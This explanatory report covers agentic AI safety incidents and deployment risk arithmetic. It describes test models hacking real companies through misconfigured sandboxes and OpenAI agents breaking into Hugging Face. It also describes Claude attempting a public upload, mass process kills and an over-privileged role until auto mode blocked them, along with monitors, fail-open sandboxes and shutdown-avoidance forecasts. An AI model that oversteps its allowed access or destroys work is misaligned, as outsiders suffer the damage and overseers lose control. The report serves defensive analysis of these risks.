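In these incidents, the models mistook real systems for part of a test, the reverse of the usual problem of evaluation awareness, and did things that would have been acceptable only in a test. Training a model to attack freely in simulations is safe only if the simulation is closed off from real systems, because the model may misjudge whether it is in one. The newest model responded best, but Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish a trend.

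Anthropic also found that 6 runs were affected among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about 4 per 100,000. Incident reports rarely include such a total. This rate does not estimate how often agents attack outsiders, or even how often they do so when a sandbox is open, because the total covers many kinds of evaluation and Anthropic does not say how many runs had the faulty configuration. If only 600 did, the rate among those would be 1%. The models also had instructions to attack, which a customer's agent would not have.

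Meta disclosed a similar case in August. One of its models was instructed to hack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website used the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta said Irregular had mistakenly given the model internet access. Meta would not tell NPR (2026) what the model did next.

Google's Gemini reached the systems of three companies in May, again during a test by Irregular that had unintended internet access. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports Google as saying that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it had identified the companies as real. This was better behaviour than Opus 4.7's, but Gemini had already gained access by then.

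These cases are not independent evidence about how well developers isolate their tests, because the same supplier made the same kind of mistake for three customers. They do provide some evidence about models, since models from three different developers all used access they should not have had. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular stressed the incidents involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That fairly describes the models' skill, but it is hardly reassuring about the tests, because it means a simple configuration error was enough to cause the incidents.

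### When a test is also a deployment

A simulation protects outsiders only if its tools cannot affect real systems. If a test environment has internet access or contains a real access key, the agent in it is deployed, even if its developers call this a test. It may be more dangerous than an ordinary deployment, because testers pick risky tasks and switch off safeguards. Anthropic now argues that developers should hold test environments to the same security standard as any other system that runs their models.

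The same mistake can happen with an agent that has nothing to do with hacking. Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on invented complaints and replaces the refund tool with a fake one, but forgets to replace the email tool. If the invented orders contain real customers' addresses, the agent will email those customers false promises of refunds. The shop could prevent this by keeping mail credentials off the test machine and starting each test only after an attempt to send an email from that machine has failed.

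Telling a model in its prompt that it is isolated does not replace this check. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, which it believed to be true, and the false statement made real targets look simulated. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, head of the monitoring company Coralogix, says the Gemini test lacked network isolation, a list of permitted targets, narrowly scoped credentials and an independent check before each action. Coralogix has a commercial interest in such controls, but Anthropic's review reached similar conclusions about checking network access and monitoring runs.

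Isolation can also fail silently when the sandbox never starts. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* documents this for agents that work on code on servers run by GitLab or a customer. By default, the agent runs even if the sandbox software is missing or lacks the system privileges it needs. GitLab adds a warning to the job's log, but the administrator's network rules do not apply, and the agent can reach any address its host machine can.

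Engineers call this failing open. A vendor might choose it because it keeps work going, but anyone who does not read the log cannot tell a protected job from an unprotected one. An administrator could set up a list of permitted domains and get no protection from it.

GitLab offers a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable" (a flow is an agent's job). When it is on, the job fails instead of running unprotected, and individual projects cannot turn it off. However, the setting checks for a command with the sandbox's name, and a project that supplies its own software image or set-up script controls what that command does. GitLab therefore says it cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. It also suggests restricting network traffic on the host machine, which would limit the agent even if the sandbox did not start.

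GitLab's documentation describes a possible fault and reports no incident caused by it. But the Irregular cases followed the same pattern. People believed that isolation was in place, and nothing broke when it was absent because the work did not depend on it. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner of the security company Pillar Security advises companies to verify that their controls stop attempted violations. Such a test would expose both faults if the company repeated it whenever the configuration changed.

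### Three actions that auto mode blocked

Reports of harm leave out cases where a limit worked. Anthropic has published three such cases from its own offices, where auto mode is the default for Claude Code.

In one incident, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. In another, a long session ended with Claude trying to kill processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, with further deletions queued. Anthropic says these would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. After each block, Claude found a safer way or consulted the user.

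In all three examples, an agent overreached during normal work, as in the deletion of Yue's emails. The failed upload also resembles the tool failures in Yang and colleagues' scenarios. The examples make it plausible that a model-based reviewer can prevent serious damage in real work and that the agent can then continue.

The three examples do not show how reliably auto mode blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic selected them for a post announcing that auto mode would become the default, and the post did not give the total number of blocks or list harmful actions that auto mode had let through. A reviewer that stopped only one dangerous action in ten could also produce three such examples. It is also uncertain what a blocked command would have done, since another control might have stopped it.

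### What companies choose to disclose

The Google case shows how easily an incident can stay private. Irregular told Google about it at the end of July, and Google confirmed it publicly on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Google said it did not have to disclose the incidents because Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. If other companies do the same, the public will hear mainly about models that did not stop, and published cases will make models look worse than they are. Staying silent would also hide faults in the test environment, which were the same whether or not the model stopped.

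Detection also depended on luck. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic began its search only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, without which these incidents might still be unknown.

Outside investigators can correct a company's account, but only for the events they are allowed to examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. Its three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But OpenAI had limited the investigation to 7–13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical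 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but excludes the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June and the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own network. The public therefore depends on OpenAI for most of what it knows about the failed escalation.

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. In a letter about the Meta case (U.S. Senate, 2026), a senator's office asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Mandatory disclosure would raise the last factor in the formula above, but companies would still need to search their records for incidents they have not yet detected.

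### Changes since the incidents

OpenAI made the most extensive changes. It is building more isolated sandboxes and separating risky work from the internet, so that one compromised service is no longer enough for a model to escape. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are paged about the most severe alerts and must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

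Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At that average pace, the agents would take about 150 more actions before the half-hour deadline. OpenAI says it ultimately wants severe alerts to shut activity down automatically.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it found the first suspicious records. It has promised to monitor its tests more broadly and check suppliers more strictly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is adding network controls and real-time monitoring designed to block agents before they reach outside systems. Google says Irregular has changed its testing processes.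 Irregular says it has fixed the known problems and is writing standards for safe testing, though its co-founder told CTech that "we still have a lot to improve".

None of these organisations appears to have published a measurement of how much its changes reduced the risk. OpenAI comes closest, with estimates made in hindsight. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, using ChatGPT's software and system prompt reduced the model's likelihood of compromising infrastructure by a factor of up to 100 or more. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

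These estimates make it plausible that safeguards OpenAI already had would have prevented much of the harm. They are weaker evidence that the same safeguards would prevent the next incident. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, so testing it on the same events would be easier than testing it on unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's summary also gives no false-positive rate for the monitor. Even if safeguards cut the risk per run a hundredfold, some risk remains across many thousands of runs.

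OpenAI plans to have its models test the new boundaries continuously with simulated attacks. If it published the share of attacks that got through before and after each change, outsiders would have a first measurement of whether the repairs work.

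## From measured rates to a decision to deploy

Whether to deploy an agent depends on the error rates of its safety checks, how often it attempts something dangerous, how much harm each failure does and how valuable its work is. A check that misses 17% of dangerous actions may be good enough for an agent that tidies a project folder but far too weak for one that pays suppliers.

### The expected value of a task

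The expected value of a task is its average result over many repetitions. For an agent, it is

*EV* = *p* · *B* − Σ *qᵢ* · *Cᵢ* − *K*,

where *p* is the chance that the agent completes the task, *B* is the benefit if it does, *qᵢ* and *Cᵢ* are the probability and cost of each possible harm, and *K* is the cost of checking the agent's work. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's official guidance for companies that use agents, describes the same comparison in words. It treats risk as a function of likelihood and severity, and asks companies to weigh that risk against the benefits.

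A guardrail can change every term. It makes harm less likely, but it costs something to run, and each harmless action it blocks may cost the agent a completed task. Let *d* be the share of the agent's actions that are dangerous and *C* the average cost of a dangerous action that takes effect. Without a guardrail, the expected harm per action is *d* · *C*. With one, the expected cost per action is

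*d* · *FN* · *C* + (1 − *d*) · *FP* · *F* + *K*,

where *FN* and *FP* are the false-negative and false-positive rates, *F* is the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless action, and *K* is now the cost of one check. The guardrail pays when this sum is smaller than *d* · *C*, which means

*d* · (1 − *FN*) · *C* > (1 − *d*) · *FP* · *F* + *K*.

The left side is the harm prevented. The right side is the cost of false blocks plus the cost of running the check.

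### Three options for the refund agent

Suppose the shop gets 10,000 complaints a year (all values in this example are invented). With no limit, the agent settles 9,880 complaints correctly, and each one saves €5 of an employee's time. In 100 cases it pays €20 that the shop did not owe. In the other 20 it makes large mistakes, such as adding an extra zero, that cost €300 each on average.

A cap rejects every refund above €50 and passes the complaint to an employee. It stops all 20 large mistakes but also 300 legitimate refunds, and the shop loses the €5 saving on each. Under full review, an employee spends €1 of working time on every refund, catches 60% of the wrong ones (about the rate in Yan's experiment) and refuses 5% of the good ones.

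| | No limit | Cap of €50 | Review of every refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints settled correctly | 9,880 | 9,580 | 9,386 |
| Staff time saved | €49,400 | €47,900 | €46,930 |
| Small wrong refunds | −€2,000 | −€2,000 | −€800 |
| Large wrong refunds | −€6,000 | €0 | −€2,400 |
| Cost of review | €0 | €0 | −€10,000 |
| Net value | €41,400 | €45,900 | €33,730 |

The cap is the best option because it prevents €6,000 of harm at a cost of €1,500. Review is worse than no limit. Even if an employee caught every wrong refund, the shop would be left with only €36,930, because the review time costs more than all the mistakes combined.

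The cap is better than no limit as long as the agent makes more than 5 large mistakes a year. If the shop sold mostly expensive teapots and more than 1,200 legitimate refunds exceeded €50, the cap would no longer be better, and the shop should raise it or tie it to the price paid. The cap also lets every small mistake through, so if those rose from 100 a year to about 1,100, reviewing every refund would become the best of the three options.

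To decide, the shop therefore only needs to know whether the rate of small mistakes is closer to 1% or 11%, which a few hundred replayed complaints could show. The benefit can be harder to estimate than the harm, as with Anthropic's unexplained figure of 25% more code changes in auto mode.

### When dangerous actions are rare

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous, and a check reviews them all. The check has the error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode, 0.4% false positives and 17% false negatives.

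| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | About 8 | About 40 |
| Allowed | About 2 | About 9,950 |

Five out of six blocks are mistakes, even though the check wrongly blocks only one in 250 harmless actions, because harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones. The check still stops most dangerous actions, but a user who looked only at the blocks might conclude that it was useless.

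Whether the check pays depends on the cost of a false block, which in auto mode is usually a single retry. Assume that a retry costs 10 cents and a review 0.1 cents. The 40 false blocks and 10,000 reviews then cost €14 in total, so the check pays if the average dangerous action would do more than about €1.70 of damage. If only one action in a million were dangerous, the agent would have to take 10 million actions before the check stopped 8 dangerous ones. The reviews and false blocks would then cost €14,000, and the check would pay only if the average dangerous action would do more than about €1,700 of damage.

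The same arithmetic applies to the choice between auto mode's two stages. The first stage alone, with 8.5% false positives and 6.6% false negatives, would stop about one more dangerous action in this example and block about 810 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if a dangerous action costs at least 780 times as much as a false block, or €78 at 10 cents per retry. Destroying a live database costs far more than that, which seems to favour the stricter setting, although a block costs more than 10 cents once blocks become common. Claude Code stops and asks the user after 20 blocks in a session, and at a false-positive rate of 8.5% the agent would reach that limit after about 235 harmless calls.

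The result is also only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. At the 81% miss rate Ji and colleagues found for unclear requests, the check would stop 2 of the 10 dangerous actions instead of 8.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 simulated complaints without a large mistake. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* reaches 0.3%. The shop can therefore rule out failure rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates. This limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

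A rate of 0.3% would mean 30 large mistakes in 10,000 complaints, more than the 20 in the example above. If the agent makes fewer than 5, the cap costs more than it saves, but the shop would need about 6,000 trials without a large mistake to show that the rate is that low.

These limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand versions of the same complaint about a broken mug provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than a thousand. A test in which the payment service always works provides no evidence about how the agent handles timeouts.

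Even large tests are likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a million replays is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10%. A developer would need about 30 million replays without the failure to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

The limit is weaker still if the people or programs that read the results can miss a failure. Partly for this reason, Williams and colleagues could rule out new misbehaviour only if it was more common than about 3 per 100,000, a rate at which they would expect 20 cases in about 700,000 conversations. An audit that recognised every case of one behaviour could have ruled out any rate above about 0.4 per 100,000.

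### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Testers can learn more from a limited number of trials by choosing cases where failure is likely and correcting for that choice. Williams and colleagues propose this as a future extension of deployment simulation. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the cases into groups, tests the risky groups more heavily, and weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of real use.

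The shop's estimate of 3 double payments per 10,000 refunds works this way. It multiplies the failure rate in simulated timeouts (30%) by the frequency of real ones (one refund in 1,000). A random sample of 2,000 complaints would contain only about two timeouts. But stratified sampling works well only when testers already know where the failures are, and the shop's estimate covers only the double payments that timeouts cause. Even if the shop also tested 1,000 complaints without a timeout and found no double payments, the rate among such complaints could still be as high as 0.3%, ten times the estimate.

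In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the model's replies. They steer a copy of the model so that it often gives harmful replies to a given query, then use importance sampling to correct for the steering. If the steered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a case. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail, but the tester must be able to steer the model and read its output probabilities, which a shop that rents its model usually cannot do.

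Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst cases in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model may answer the same query differently each time. A query that got a safe answer in the test may still have a chance of one in 10,000 of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, *p*, and convert it into a score, *s* = −log(−log *p*). For the ten highest-scoring queries, they fit a straight line,

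log(1/*n*) = *a* · *s* + *b*,

where one query in *n* scores *s* or higher. They then extend the line to values of *n* far larger than the test.

For example, suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. On the fitted line, −log *p* shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful reply.

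Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If query *i* has probability *pᵢ* of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply to *n* queries is 1 − Π(1 − *pᵢ*). At a probability of one in 10,000 per query, 10,000 queries produce at least one harmful reply 63% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests, some using only 100 queries, 72% were within that range. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Erring towards overestimates is safer here, because underestimates give developers false confidence.

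They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to pick a misaligned answer, such as one that avoids a shutdown. These forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the questions were multiple choice, and a model's answers may not match what it does when it has tools. The method is still unproven for agents that work over many steps. For such agents, estimating each elicitation probability could require hundreds of simulated runs, although *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a sampling method that might produce these estimates with less computation.

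The forecasts depend on strong assumptions. Real queries must come from the same distribution as the test queries, and users must not adapt to the model's replies. An attacker who rewords a complaint until the agent gives in violates both assumptions. The straight line must also continue beyond the observed cases, and because it is fitted to only ten points, a few unusual queries can change its slope. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test set, so forecasts for billions of queries go well beyond that range.

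### Where expected values mislead

Expected values work well for losses that the shop can absorb many times over. Suppose the refund agent also had access to the full customer database, with a 1% chance each year of a leak that costs €2 million. The expected loss is €20,000 a year, so an agent that earns €45,900 would still be profitable on average. But the leak would bankrupt the shop, and the chance of that over ten years is almost 10%, so the owner can reasonably refuse the risk. The owner could keep the formula by assigning bankruptcy a cost above €2 million, but the answer would then depend mostly on a number they made up.

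The formula also usually leaves out costs to other people. The shop's €2 million covers only what the shop pays, but the customers whose addresses leaked would bear much of the harm. Similarly, OpenAI decided to run the evaluation from which its agents escaped, but Hugging Face suffered the break-in. A company can count outsiders' losses in full, but those people still never agreed to the risk.

Failures can also share a cause. An update that makes the model misread prices would affect every refund until somebody noticed. A shared cause may not change the average number of mistakes, but it makes them happen together. An average of 20 large mistakes a year could mean 20 every year, or 200 in a single night once a decade. When a company relies on two checks, a shared cause can also raise the average. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss 1% if their misses are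 independent, but up to 10% if they have the same blind spot.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes such a case. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises one minor tool gains all of that access and can approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes. A calculation that treated the risk to each system as small and independent would miss this danger.

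Finally, the probabilities may be unknown. OpenAI's deployment simulation drew on more than a million real conversations and still underestimated the rate of one behaviour by a factor of 21. A partial remedy is to calculate how high a probability would have to be to change the decision. That works for the cap, because the agent's record can show whether it makes more than 5 large mistakes a year. It doesn't work for the database leak, where the break-even point is a yearly chance of about 2.3%, because the shop has no data that could distinguish 3% from 0.01%.

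### Fixed limits and risk tiers

The alternative is to forbid some actions, or require a person's approval for them, whatever their expected value. Official guidance strongly favours this approach. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. According to a commentary by TinyFish, the guidance puts resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods mature.

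For actions that remain allowed, the agencies recommend stricter approval as the stakes rise. Several agents should approve moderate-stakes actions, and a person should also approve high-stakes ones. Using several agents adds less protection if they all run on the same model and share its blind spots.

IMDA lists factors that raise the likelihood of harm, such as complex tasks and exposure to outside content, and others that raise its severity, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse. Its framework includes an example from Dayos, a business software company that uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

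| Tier | Examples | Share of requests | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests | 60% | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | Changes to the accounting structure, failed connections | 30% | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
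| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | Changes to live systems, security and permissions | 10% | Nothing |

Dayos says the agent saves it $121,000 a year in software licences, but the example includes no error rates, so it illustrates how to set up tiers without showing that these tiers are safe. The lowest tier looks questionable. An administrator can reset a password again, but if the agent first gave it to an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the impostor would be the one confirming. A company that sorts actions by reversibility also has to consider what each action makes possible.

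Tiers also reduce reliance on the agent's own confidence. Rittenhouse and Johnson, whose advice Help Net Security summarises, would send every high-impact action to a person whatever the confidence score, and let low-impact actions run unattended only when confidence is high. A hijacked or mistaken agent may be very confident, so a high score should not be enough to allow an action that could ruin the company.

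Fixed limits also have drawbacks. Dayos's agent cannot install an urgent security fix at night, even if waiting until morning is more dangerous. Limits on single actions don't prevent harm that builds up over many actions. A hijacked refund agent could stay below the €50 cap and pay out €49 a thousand times. Somebody also has to choose the cap, which again requires weighing prevented harm against false blocks.

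The two approaches therefore work better together. The shop could use fixed limits for losses it could not survive or has no right to impose on others, and expected values for the rest. It would deny the agent access to the customer database without trying to estimate the chance of a leak, and set the cap by comparing costs, as above. It could also limit total refunds to €1,500 a day, nearly three times the €550 or so that it would normally pay out if the average refund is €20. This limit would hold whatever caused the refunds and however wrong the shop's estimates were, so a hijacked agent could make only about 30 refunds of €49 a day.

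ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend starting with little access and autonomy and extending both in steps. The shop can use the cap to gather evidence for the next step. The enforcement point records every refund above €50 that the agent requests, and the employee who takes over the complaint finds out whether the amount was right. The shop learns how often the agent makes large mistakes without paying for them. After about 6,000 complaints without a large mistake, or seven months at the rate in the example, expected value alone could justify removing the cap. If the shop switched to a new model, it would have to start the count again.
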